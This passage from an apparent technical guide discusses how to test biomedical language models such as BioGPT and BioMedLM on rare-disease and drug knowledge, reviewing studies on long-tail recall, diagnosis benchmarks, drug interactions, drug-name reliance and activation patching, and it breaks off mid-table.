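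BioMedLM chose each word at random from the 50 most likely candidates, giving more likely words a better chance. Another run with the same prompt would therefore produce a different text, perhaps with different errors. Someone testing the model this way should generate several passages for each prompt and check them all, not only the best.

Yun and colleagues showed some of the texts to 16 experts on systematic reviews in March and April 2023. Only four were clinicians. Most of the others were researchers, professors or journal editors, so the study is better evidence about systematic reviews than about patient care. Each expert saw two of six sample texts and a third text on a subject they had worked on themselves. Only one of the six sample texts was BioMedLM's.

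All 16 experts found at least some of the texts hard to tell from real reviews at first glance, and their objections came from closer reading. An epidemiologist with clinical training said that the BioMedLM text covered only part of the evidence and did not assess the risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in a study's design distorted its results. Another expert read a text on a familiar subject and found that it cited evidence that was not in the expert's own review and drew conclusions that the review did not support.

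Knowing how reviews work was not always enough to catch an error. One epidemiologist could identify suspicious statements but said only a specialist in the disease or treatment could tell whether they were wrong. One professor also warned that having to verify every number could use up the time the model saved.

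## Testing rare diseases and rarely published facts

BioGPT wrote fluent but wrong profiles of two obscure drug candidates. A tester needs to know whether a model's accuracy generally falls when fewer papers state a fact. The answer matters most for people with rare diseases, though a disease that few people have can still be the subject of many papers.

### Three kinds of rarity

A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the number of such diseases at more than 7,000 in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Cystic fibrosis is one of them, but a language model can learn about it from tens of thousands of papers. Type 1 diabetes is common and appears in more than 106,000 PubMed papers, yet only a few may mention one of its more unusual complications.

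| What is rare | How a tester can measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Prevalence classes in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases | Cystic fibrosis |
| Papers about the disease | A PubMed search for its name and synonyms | A genetic syndrome first described last year |
| Papers that state the fact | The co-occurrence count, which is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the object | An unusual complication of type 1 diabetes |

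A test that varies one of these measures provides little evidence about the other two. Some apparent disagreements between the studies below arise because the studies measured different kinds of rarity.

The evidence that language models recall frequently mentioned facts better than rare ones comes from outside medicine. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a general-knowledge question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents, and this was true even of a model with 176 billion parameters. The researchers found that the relationship was causal, partly by retraining models. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer well when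 few training documents support the answer. BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM are at the small end of the range of model sizes in the study.

### How CliKT counts the papers behind a fact

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, applied the same idea to medicine and tested both BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM. They built a set of questions called CliKT (Clinical Knowledge Triples) in five steps:

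1. **Collect the facts.** The triples come from SNOMED CT, the terminology for health records. They cover 21 relations, such as the part of the body a disease affects, the organism that causes it, or the active ingredient of a medicine.
2. **Find the names in PubMed.** A program called PubTator tags the diseases, drugs and other entities in about 37 million abstracts. A second program, SapBERT, matches those tags to the names in the triples, so that "hypertension" also finds "high blood pressure".
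3. **Count the abstracts** that contain both the subject and the object.
4. **Write a question** from a template. The triple "diabetes, treated by, insulin" becomes "What is Diabetes treated by?"
5. **Compare the model's answer** with the object of the triple.

Yi and colleagues call a fact long-tail if its count is below 10. Of the 28,375 facts in the test set, 22,952 (81 percent) are long-tail and only 210 (0.7 percent) have a count of 1,000 or more.

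The count is a rough guide to what was in each model's training text. It covers far more abstracts than the 15 million that BioGPT trained on, including many published later. It also leaves out the full articles in BioMedLM's training text, which could contain facts missing from every abstract. And an abstract can contain both names without stating the fact. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that counting by sentence would be more precise.

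### BioMedLM's accuracy by number of papers

The published version of the study gives exact accuracies for BioMedLM and for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Abstracts mentioning both names | Facts in the test | BioMedLM | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 22,952 | 38.2% | 48.0% |
| 10–99 | 4,110 | 41.8% | 51.9% |
| 100–999 | 1,103 | 43.8% | 61.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 210 | 43.9% | 62.8% |

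In the paper's table, BioMedLM's accuracy is 5.7 percentage points lower on the least published facts than on the most published ones, a relative drop of 13 percent. The text gives the relative drop as 22.86 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table is the safer source because it shows the numbers behind the comparison. Yi and colleagues plot a similar decline for BioGPT-Large but don't print the values, so exact accuracies aren't available.

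The score for the most published facts is also the least certain, because it comes from only 210 questions. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 51 percent, which includes BioMedLM's score on long-tail facts. The 10–99 group provides better evidence for a frequency effect. It is large enough to give an interval of about 40 to 43 percent, which is above the 38 to 39 percent for long-tail facts. A similar test would be better if it drew equal numbers of questions from each group.

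GPT-4o-mini did better than BioMedLM in every group, but its accuracy fell much further, by 14.8 points. It seems to have learned much more than BioMedLM about well-published facts but only somewhat more about obscure ones.

BioMedLM's 38 percent on long-tail facts is surprisingly high. On BioLAMA, an earlier set of biomedical triples, the best model's first answer was right about 7 percent of the time. BioMedLM is larger and newer than that model, but CliKT may also be easier. Some SNOMED CT facts can be guessed from the question, such as which part of the body a kidney infection affects. Sung and colleagues removed triples whose subject contains the object from BioLAMA, while Yi and colleagues describe no such filter for CliKT. Many facts also share an answer, since CliKT's 28,375 triples have only 4,706 different objects, and the paper reports no score for always giving the most common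 one. BioMedLM therefore probably got some of the facts that almost no abstract states right by inferring the answer from the name or guessing a common one.

Other features of CliKT could lower the scores. It asks base models full questions, although they do better with unfinished sentences, and some templates are garbled, such as "What does [SUBJECT] interprets?" The 43.93 percent figure is probably an average over several runs or includes credit for partly correct answers, because no whole number of correct answers out of 210 gives that percentage. These problems make the absolute accuracies hard to interpret, but they affect the comparison between groups less, unless garbled or self-answering questions are more common in one group.

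### When one question has several right answers

Yi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to one-to-many facts, in which the same subject and relation have several correct objects. Type 1 diabetes has one treatment entry, insulin therapy. Evans syndrome, in which the immune system destroys the patient's own blood cells, has three in their illustration: corticosteroids, rituximab and removal of the spleen. One-to-many facts make up 90.4 percent of the long-tail group, and models do worse on them. BioGPT-Large was more than twice as accurate on one-to-one facts as on one-to-many facts. Accuracy on one-to-one facts hardly changed with the number of papers.

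The proportions of the two types can explain only a small part of the decline, because one-to-many facts dominate every group. Their share is still 82.3 percent among facts with 1,000 or more papers, 8.1 points lower than in the long tail. For long-tail facts, BioMedLM was 42.19 percent more accurate (in relative terms) on one-to-one facts than on one-to-many facts. Together with its overall 38.2 percent, this implies accuracies of about 52 and 37 percent. The effect of the different proportions is then

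$$(0.904 - 0.823) \times (52.2 - 36.7) \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points},$$

out of a total decline of 5.7. Most of the rest must come from the one-to-many facts themselves, on which accuracy rises with the number of papers.

The scoring could produce that rise even if the model had lost no knowledge. CliKT treats each triple as a separate test with one accepted answer, so an identically worded question about the treatment of Evans syndrome appears three times, with corticosteroids accepted once, rituximab once and removal of the spleen once. A model that always gives its most probable answer will give the same one each time. If that answer is "corticosteroids", the model scores one out of three, although all three answers were correct. Across all one-to-many facts, a model that gives one correct answer per question can score at most 50 percent under this rule.

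The rule also especially penalizes rarely published answers. Suppose one treatment for a disease appears with it in 1,500 papers and another in five. A model that has learned both will probably name the first, since next-token training favours the more frequent answer. CliKT then records a success among the most published facts and a failure in the long tail. Repeated over thousands of diseases, this would look like a steep drop in recall for rarely published facts.

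Yi and colleagues partly recognize this, writing that one-to-many facts make it more likely that the correct answers "will not align with the model's output". Accuracy is flat on one-to-one facts, where the problem can't arise. This fits the idea that scoring accounts for much of the decline but doesn't prove it, because one-to-one facts may belong to easier relations, such as a medicine's active ingredient, which often appears in the product's name. Kandpal and colleagues found that frequency had a causal effect on how accurately models answered general-knowledge questions, most of which have one answer, so a real effect in medicine is likely too.

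The published results don't give the size of each part. Rescoring the same answers against every listed object would show it without new model runs. In a new test, a tester can handle one-to-many facts fairly in two ways. The tester can merge the triples and accept any listed object, as BioLAMA does, which measures whether the model knows at least one treatment. Or the tester can ask for a list and report the share of known treatments it contains, which is a better test of obscure ones. With either method, reporting one-to-one facts separately helps check the scoring.

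### How the mix of questions changes the score

A single average depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. If a share $w_g$ of the questions falls in group $g$, and the model's accuracy in that group is $a_g$, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

The table below applies this formula to the accuracies from CliKT for two invented clinics. In the general clinic, 70 percent of questions concern facts with at least 1,000 papers, 20 percent facts with 100–999, 8 percent facts with 10–99, and 2 percent long-tail facts. In the genetics clinic, the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, in the same order.

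| Mix of questions | BioMedLM | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with 1,000 or more papers only | 43.9% | 62.8% |
| CliKT's own mix | 39.0% | 49.2% |
| General clinic (illustrative) | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| Genetics clinic (illustrative) | 41.0% | 53.4% |

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, appears to know about half of the facts on CliKT and over 60 percent in the general clinic. Its lead over BioMedLM also grows, from 10 points to 18. CliKT's mix of facts reflects how many entries of each kind SNOMED CT has, which is not particularly related to how often people ask about them.

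A hospital could estimate its own mix by collecting a few hundred real questions and looking up the co-occurrence count for each. It should still report the long-tail score separately, because in the general clinic, a model that got every long-tail fact wrong would lose less than one point on its average, but the affected patients might have nobody nearby who could spot the error. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also argue that current evaluations obscure such failures in their survey of research on rare facts, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

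### What newer models recall about rare diseases

Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, ran the broadest direct test of recall. They gave six general-purpose models the names of all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, one at a time, and asked for each disease's main symptoms and causal genes. The models, which did not include BioGPT or BioMedLM, ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

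The models recalled genes much better than symptoms. For a typical disease, Claude named 64 percent of the known genes and GPT-4o 61 percent, while the four open models named 35 to 50 percent. All six also named genes that the databases don't list. For symptoms, Groza and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If a database lists 15 symptoms and a model lists 10, two of them correct, the index is $2/(15+10-2) \approx 0.09$. The median was below 0.10 for every model. With partial credit for near misses, scores rose, and the two commercial models reached a median of about 0.55 out of 1. Groza and colleagues suggest that genes are easier because each has one standard symbol, while doctors describe the same symptom in many ways.

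As with one-to-many facts, some of the apparent errors were correct answers missing from the database. Groza and colleagues reviewed 130 symptoms that the commercial models had suggested in body systems where Orphanet listed nothing for the disease. Published case reports supported 42 percent of them, another 27 percent were already in OMIM, a second database, and about 31 percent were invalid. The valid share may be lower outside this sample, because an automated search of PubMed abstracts found no support for any of the new suggestions for the typical disease. Even so, a tester who relies on one database will mark some true statements as hallucinations.

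The number of patients with a disease made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Models described some of the rarest diseases about as well as comparatively common ones such as tuberous sclerosis. Groza and colleagues conclude that models don't merely mirror how often the web mentions something. Their data don't support that conclusion, because they compared accuracy with prevalence rather than with the number of papers about each disease. Prevalence is a poor substitute for that number because researchers often study very rare genetic diseases closely to learn about a gene.

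### Rare-disease diagnosis from memory

Most recent tests do the reverse, listing a patient's symptoms and asking for the disease. The model then has to recall several facts, combine them, and compare possible diagnoses. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues pooled 15 such studies with 39,529 cases. Models used alone ranked the correct disease first in 35.4 percent of cases, while systems with additions such as a search tool or fine-tuning did so in 52.5 percent.

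Pooled accuracy was 52.0 percent on RareBench, where 29 percent of diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 21.7 percent on the Phenopacket Store, where 53 percent are that rare. Prevalence may explain this gap, although Groza and colleagues did not find such an effect. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues could classify only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases by prevalence, and the tests differ in other ways. A third test, MAC Medline, has nearly the same share of very rare diseases as RareBench, yet models working alone scored 16 to 20 percent on it, compared with 32 to 46 percent for the best ones on RareBench. MAC Medline has one case per disease, while RareBench repeats some diseases many times, so a model that does well on a few of them can score highly.

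All 19 pooled results had a high risk of bias. The most common reason was that the published cases might have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

Three studies tested successive OpenAI models without tools on cases from the Phenopacket Store, so their results give a rough view of progress over time. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* that GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 19.9 percent of 4,917 cases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) reported in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that the reasoning model o1-preview did so in 23.6 percent of 5,213 cases, and that older, specialized diagnostic programs were still more accurate. GPT-5.4, the newest of the three models, scored 22.9 percent on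 873 cases in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* by Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026).

These results suggest that recall of rare diseases improved little between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, even though the models became far better at most other tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different cases and the GPT-5.4 sample deliberately included diseases that are hard to find in databases. For diseases with no link to Orphanet, which are often newly described or poorly indexed, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first only 10.7 percent of the time. This rose to 60.7 percent when the model could search biomedical databases and follow a written diagnostic procedure, so information it could not recall was available in those databases.

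Scores can also vary with how a study matches disease names. On cases from the same collection, Groza and colleagues found that the models' top ten answers included the correct disease only about 10 percent of the time or less, even though GPT-4o was one of the models. They then gave LIRICAL, a conventional diagnostic program, the symptom lists the models had written. LIRICAL found about as many diagnoses with Claude's lists as with Orphanet's own. Claude had evidently stored useful information about these diseases that it didn't use well when asked for a diagnosis. A low diagnostic score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying facts.

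Fine-tuning a small model may not help with diseases left out of the fine-tuning data. MINT, a system in the pooled review, uses a 3-billion-parameter model, about the size of BioMedLM. It correctly diagnosed 47.6 percent of cases when its training examples included the disease and 7.0 percent when they did not. A test of a fine-tuned BioMedLM on rare diseases should therefore exclude the tested diseases from the fine-tuning data, as DisKnE does.

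Patients whose doctors could not diagnose them are even harder for models to diagnose. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 515 patients whom specialists at the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network had eventually diagnosed. From memory, the model ranked the right disease first for 16.7 percent of them. Giving it tools and a diagnostic procedure adapted to such patients raised this to only 20.4 percent, a far smaller gain than on published cases.

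## Testing what the models say about drugs

BioGPT's output described hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Researchers had tested the drug for that disease, so the pairing was right but the relation was wrong. To catch such errors, a test has to check the relation in the model's output as well as the two names. No published study appears to have measured how well BioGPT or BioMedLM recalls drug interactions or contraindications (circumstances in which a patient must not take a drug), so much of the evidence below comes from other models.

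### Why drug facts are hard to recall

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. At least four true statements connect it with stroke:

- It prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots.
- It can cause strokes, because it makes bleeding in the brain more likely.
- Researchers tested it against aspirin in people whose earlier stroke had not come from a clot in the heart, and it worked no better.
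- Doctors must not give it to someone who is having a stroke from bleeding in the brain.

A model that has learned only that "warfarin" and "stroke" often occur together can't tell these statements apart.

Many drug facts hold only for a certain dose, patient or date, as with bicalutamide and hydroxychloroquine. US labels rule out warfarin in pregnancy except for some women with mechanical heart valves. A knowledge triple doesn't record these conditions, so the tester has to put them in the prompt or choose facts that hold without them.

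Drug names also make testing harder. Coumadin and Jantoven are both brand names for warfarin, and a model may state a fact about the drug correctly when prompted with one name but not with another.

### Why literature coverage is not accuracy

One way to check a model's claims about drugs is to look for them in PubMed. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT generate pairs linking a disease to a drug, gene or symptom. A program then searched three sets of abstracts for each pair.

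| Link | Pairs | Coverage, 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and drug | 2,625 | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Disease and gene | 5,008 | 83% | 83% | 89% |
| Disease and symptom | 5,466 | 49% | 53% | 62% |

The paper's abstract summarizes these results as coverage of 89–91 percent for drugs and genes and 49–62 percent for symptoms. Coverage is the share of pairs whose terms appear together in at least one abstract. The program did not check how the abstract related them, so an abstract reporting that a drug failed would count as support for the pair. Hamed and colleagues state that their method does not label a link as correct or incorrect.

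Hamed and colleagues define a disease–drug link as one between a disease and a drug used to treat or manage it. The three sample pairs they print link breast cancer to carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma to zidovudine (an HIV drug) and high cholesterol to fluoxetine (an antidepressant). None of these drugs is a standard treatment for the disease it is paired with. The paper also calls a link between lapatinib and a type of lung cancer "proven correct", but the FDA has approved lapatinib for breast cancer, not for lung cancer.

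Correct answers can also look doubtful when a medical vocabulary doesn't cover their wording. ChatGPT often described symptoms in everyday words, such as "sad mood" instead of the medical term "depression", which probably explains part of the low figure for symptoms.

The coverage figures would be more informative if the paper also reported coverage for randomly re-paired diseases and drugs. If those random pairs had a coverage of 80 percent, for example, ChatGPT's 90 percent would be only weak evidence that its pairs were related.

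### Choosing false statements

A test can show whether a model tells relations apart only if it includes false statements that look about as plausible as the true ones. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing In-context Learning, Fine-tuning and Supervised Learning*, Groves, Wang and colleagues (2023) took true triples from ChEBI, a database of biologically important chemicals, and made false ones in three ways. They then asked BioGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label each triple true or false. Guessing would get about 50 percent of the labels right.

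| How the researchers made the false triples | GPT-4's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paired two chemicals or roles at random | 91.6% |
| Replaced the object with a close relative, such as "estrogen" for "androgen" | 87.4% |
| Swapped the subject and the object | 76.6% |

The swapped triples, which contain exactly the same names as the true ones, were the hardest. A test that uses only random pairs would miss this weakness.

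BioGPT labelled too many triples "false". Groves and colleagues suspected that this was because the examples in the prompt had three true triples first and three false ones last, so they also tried a random order. True-or-false labels therefore have the same weakness as the yes-or-no questions discussed earlier.

A better method is to give the model an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of a true ending $o^{+}$ and a false one $o^{-}$:

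$$M = \frac{1}{m^{+}}\ln P(o^{+} \mid q) \;-\; \frac{1}{m^{-}}\ln P(o^{-} \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, and $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the numbers of tokens in the two endings. The model passes if $M$ is above zero. A model choosing at random would pass half of these comparisons, but only a quarter of the items that require passing two independent comparisons. The earlier check for prompt bias applies here too, with "this drug" in place of the drug's name.

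### A test plan for five relations

| Relation | Reference source | Template | Matched false ending | Reversed or negated item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication (approved use) | Current national drug label | "[Drug] is approved for the treatment of" | A related disease that is not on the label | "[Drug] is not approved for the treatment of" |
| Contraindication | The label's contraindications | "[Drug] must not be given to patients with" | A condition that the drug treats | "[Drug] is recommended for patients with" |
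| Interaction | An interaction checker and the label | "The effect of [drug] is increased by" | A similar drug that does not interact | Ask which of the two drugs the interaction affects |
| Adverse effect | The label's adverse reactions | "A serious side effect of [drug] is" | A side effect of another drug for the same disease | "Doctors prescribe [drug] to prevent" |
| Mechanism | A pharmacology database | "[Drug] works by blocking" | The target of another drug for the same disease | "[Drug] works by activating" |

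A negated prompt such as "Warfarin is not approved for the treatment of" has thousands of true endings, so the tester can't list them all. The tester only needs to check that the drug's real use becomes less likely when "not" is added. If it stays the most likely ending, the model's prediction is probably based on the drug's name alone.

False endings for interactions are the hardest to find. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes Lexicomp, MediQ and Micromedex as established systems for checking interactions, but a pair of drugs may be missing from a checker because nobody has studied them together. The false ending should be a drug that researchers have tested with the first one and found to have no important interaction with it.

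Questions about adverse effects need a long answer key, because a drug label may list dozens and the tester should accept any of them. UBC's *Facilitated Access to Drug Safety Information via the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 could extract lists of adverse reactions from drug labels. A tester could build the key this way and have a pharmacist check a sample.

### Warfarin as a worked example

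The facts in this table are standard pharmacology, but a tester should check each one against a current label before using it.

| Relation | Prompt | True ending | False ending | Reversed or negated prompt, and what should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | "Warfarin is approved for preventing stroke in patients with" | atrial fibrillation | sickle cell disease | "Warfarin is not approved for preventing stroke in patients with": atrial fibrillation becomes less likely |
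| Contraindication | "Warfarin must not be given to patients with" | bleeding in the brain | a mechanical heart valve | "Warfarin is recommended for patients with": the heart valve becomes the better ending |
| Interaction | "The effect of warfarin is increased by the stomach drug" | cimetidine | famotidine | "When a patient takes cimetidine with warfarin, the drug that builds up in the blood is": warfarin beats cimetidine |
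| Adverse effect | "The main danger of treatment with warfarin is" | bleeding | a fall in platelets | "Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent": blood clots beat bleeding |
| Mechanism | "Warfarin works by blocking" | vitamin K epoxide reductase | factor Xa | "Warfarin works by activating": vitamin K epoxide reductase becomes less likely |

Each false ending is close to the truth. Sickle cell disease also raises the risk of stroke, but doctors use other treatments to prevent those strokes. Heparin, another anti-clotting drug, can cause a fall in platelets, and rivaroxaban, a third, targets factor Xa. Cimetidine and famotidine have similar names and both reduce stomach acid, but only cimetidine substantially slows the breakdown of warfarin.

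A model might choose "bleeding" both as the main danger of warfarin and as the thing warfarin prevents. The first answer would be scored as correct, but the two answers together show that the model has linked "warfarin" and "bleeding" without learning how they are related. The sample sizes given earlier apply to each relation separately, so a full test should cover at least a hundred drugs.

### Finding interactions without raising false alarms

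*A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* attributes nearly 3 percent of hospital admissions to drug interactions. In an early test, *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions*, Juhi, Pipil and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about 40 interactions from the literature. According to a later review, *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development*, 19 answers were correct and definite, 20 were correct but inconclusive, and one was wrong. All 40 interactions were real, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100 percent.

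In *Can large language models detect drug-drug interactions leading to adverse drug reactions?* (2025), which other papers cite as Sicard et al., Achalme, Babin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 104 reports of adverse reactions from the French national drug-safety database for 2022. A drug interaction was involved in 82 of the reports but not in the other 22. Each model received the same prompt and a summary of the case.

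ChatGPT detected 99 percent of the interactions, and Claude and Gemini each detected 95 percent. On the full set of questions about the interactions, ChatGPT answered 66 percent correctly, Claude 68 percent and Gemini 33 percent. Achalme and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably rule out an interaction when there was none. The detection rates alone therefore overstate the models' reliability.

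The 22 cases without an interaction are also too few for a precise estimate of false alarms. If a model had judged all 22 correctly, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its true accuracy on such cases would still extend down to about 85 percent. Every patient in the cases had already had an adverse reaction, a clue that someone asking whether two drugs are safe together usually can't give the model.

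False alarms matter because most pairs of drugs don't interact in a clinically important way. Let $s$ be the share of real interactions that a model detects, $c$ the share of harmless pairs that it clears, and $\pi$ the share of all pairs that interact. The share of its warnings that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 5 percent of the pairs on patients' medication lists interact, and a model detects 99 percent of those pairs and clears 70 percent of the harmless ones. Only 15 percent of its warnings would be correct. If it cleared 95 percent of the harmless pairs, that figure would rise to 51 percent. A user who receives mostly false warnings may start to ignore the real ones, so a test report should give $s$ and $c$ separately.

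### Guessing from the end of a name

The ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin antibiotic, so like "-pril" and "-citabine", it is a clue to what a drug does. A model that has learned this ending can answer correctly about a drug without having learned anything else about it, but it can also answer wrongly if the drug differs from others in its class.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested ten models on invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". The models often accepted these as real drugs and described what the drugs treated. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, were among the worst. On open-ended questions, they often treated even meaningless names as medicines. BioGPT and BioMedLM were not in the study, but BioGPT's error about apricitabine looks similar.

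To measure how much a model relies on the ending of a real name, Mo and colleagues changed its parts. They compared the probability of the correct answer for the real name ($p_{\text{real}}$), for a meaningless beginning with the real ending ($p_{\text{ending}}$), and for a wholly meaningless name ($p_{\text{none}}$):

$$\text{reliance on the ending} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

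Suppose the probability is 0.80 with the real name, 0.56 with the ending alone and 0.20 with a meaningless replacement. The score is then 0.36/0.60, so the ending alone accounts for 60 percent of the gain from the real name. Mo and colleagues averaged the score over ten sets of meaningless replacements. The method requires the model's probabilities, which a tester can get from BioGPT and BioMedLM.

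Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 12 to 18 percent of 653 real drugs, depending on the task. For another 51 to 59 percent, its response to the real name did not differ reliably from its response to a meaningless name. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the institute that built Olmo, adds that the model relied more on the ending when a drug was rarer in its training text.

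When models guess this way, they can attribute facts about one real drug to another. Olmo 3 said that antazoline, an antihistamine, works like naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. Mo and colleagues also examined 70 answers that accepted an invented drug as real and found that 79 percent contained claims that apply to a real drug. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models relied too heavily on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

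A tester can use invented names with real drug-name endings to check whether a model accepts a drug that doesn't exist, and pairs such as cimetidine and famotidine to check whether it confuses real drugs with similar names.

### Brand and generic names

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested whether models treat a drug's generic and brand names the same way. They used RxNorm, a US database of drug names, to match 2,271 generic names with 6,961 brand names. They replaced generic names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions, and physicians checked the changes.

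Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percent, with Llama-3-70B dropping from 76.6 to 69.7 percent. When asked directly, the larger models could match more than 97 percent of the brand names to the right generic name, so most of their errors did not come from failing to recognize the drug. They had stored the link between the two names but did not always use it to answer a medical question.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because models had memorized some of the original questions, but their data fit this explanation poorly. They found text from 99 percent of the MedQA test questions in a large public training set, compared with 34 percent for MedMCQA, yet accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. Another possible cause is that generic names were more common than brand names in the training sets they searched. Research papers also mostly use generic names, so BioGPT and BioMedLM may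 have particular trouble with brand names, but no one seems to have tested this.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted brand and generic drug names in models' answers to questions about mental health. For each drug, the table shows the share of answers mentioning it that used the brand name, alone or alongside the generic one.

| Drug (brand) | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
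|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |

The study shows that an answer key without brand names would cause more scoring errors on patients' questions than on clinicians'. It did not test whether accuracy changed with the name, so it does not repeat the 2024 experiment. A tester should ask each question about a drug under both its brand name and its generic name, then report the accuracy for each and how often the answer changes.

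### Direct evidence on BioGPT and BioMedLM

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest direct result on either model's knowledge of drugs. Its two-choice questions ask which compound belongs to a given class, using categories from the US National Library of Medicine.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|
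| BioGPT | 60% | 20% |
| BioMistral-7B | 86% | 72% |
| Gemma3-4B | 86% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 80% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 92% | 84% |

The last column corrects for guessing, as with the exam scores. Because each question has two options instead of four, the share known is twice the accuracy, minus 1.

BioGPT's score may understate how much it can recall about drugs. Khwaja and colleagues took the option with the higher probability as the model's answer, so a base model that always gave "A" a higher probability than "B" would score about 50 percent regardless of what it had learned. The other models' scores may be too high because the wrong options were chosen at random. In one example from the paper, the options for a drug that narrows blood vessels are ergotamine, a migraine drug, and Araldite, a glue.

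For the other relations, the evidence is thinner still:

| Relation | Direct evidence on BioGPT or BioMedLM | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | A few BioGPT passages, and CliKT scores that combine 21 relations | Bio-LM had a correct drug in its top five for 40% of diseases |
| Contraindication | None found | None found on recall alone |
| Interaction | None on recall (BioGPT's F1 of 40.76% is for reading documents) | Newer models detect most real interactions but raise false alarms |
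| Adverse effect | A few passages | Mostly studies of finding adverse effects in supplied text |
| Mechanism | BioGPT's 60% on drug classes, and a few passages | 86–92% on the same questions, and guesses based on name endings |

Evidence on adverse effects is lacking even though there has been much research in the area. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) covers 83 studies from January 2022 to March 2026. But the tasks in these studies, such as detecting and extracting reactions and sorting reports, draw heavily on existing text, so they measure how well models read more than what they recall.

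### Locating drug knowledge inside a model

Khwaja and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that hold knowledge about drug classes. They did this only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, using a method called activation patching:

1. They gave the model a question, such as which compound narrows blood vessels, and saved its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token.
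2. They changed the drug class in the question so that the other option became correct, and ran the model again.
3. They repeated the second run with some of the activations replaced by those from the first. If this moved the model back toward its first answer, the replaced activations carried information about the drug class.

The strongest effects within the name of the class came from about the first ten of the 32 layers and from tokens in the middle of the name. Earlier work on general facts had pointed to the last token instead. Replacing groups of layers at the middle tokens had an average maximum effect of 0.76, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the first answer.

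In a second experiment, Khwaja and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to distinguish opposite drug classes, such as drugs that stimulate a receptor and drugs that block it. The classifiers did poorly with the activations of single tokens but almost perfectly with the sum over all the tokens in the class name, even before the first layer had processed them. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread over several tokens and is present from the start.

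The first experiment supports the idea that early layers process the name of the class, but the second is much weaker evidence of medical knowledge. Each token has a fixed representation before the first layer, so the sums of these representations for "alpha-agonists" and "alpha-antagonists" differ just because the words do. A classifier could separate them even if the model encoded nothing about what either class of drug does.

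## Replacing the model or correcting it

If BioGPT or BioMedLM fails the tests above, users can switch to a general-purpose model, give the model sources to read before it answers (retrieval), or change individual facts inside it (knowledge editing). They can also combine these options. Switching models makes sense when the failures are widespread, while editing makes sense only when they are few and known.

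### Specialised and general-purpose models of equal size

The best argument for keeping a specialised model is Bolton and colleagues' comparison of BioMedLM with GPT-Neo 2.7B. The two models have similar designs and nearly the same number of parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned both for each test.

| Test | BioMedLM | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Difference |
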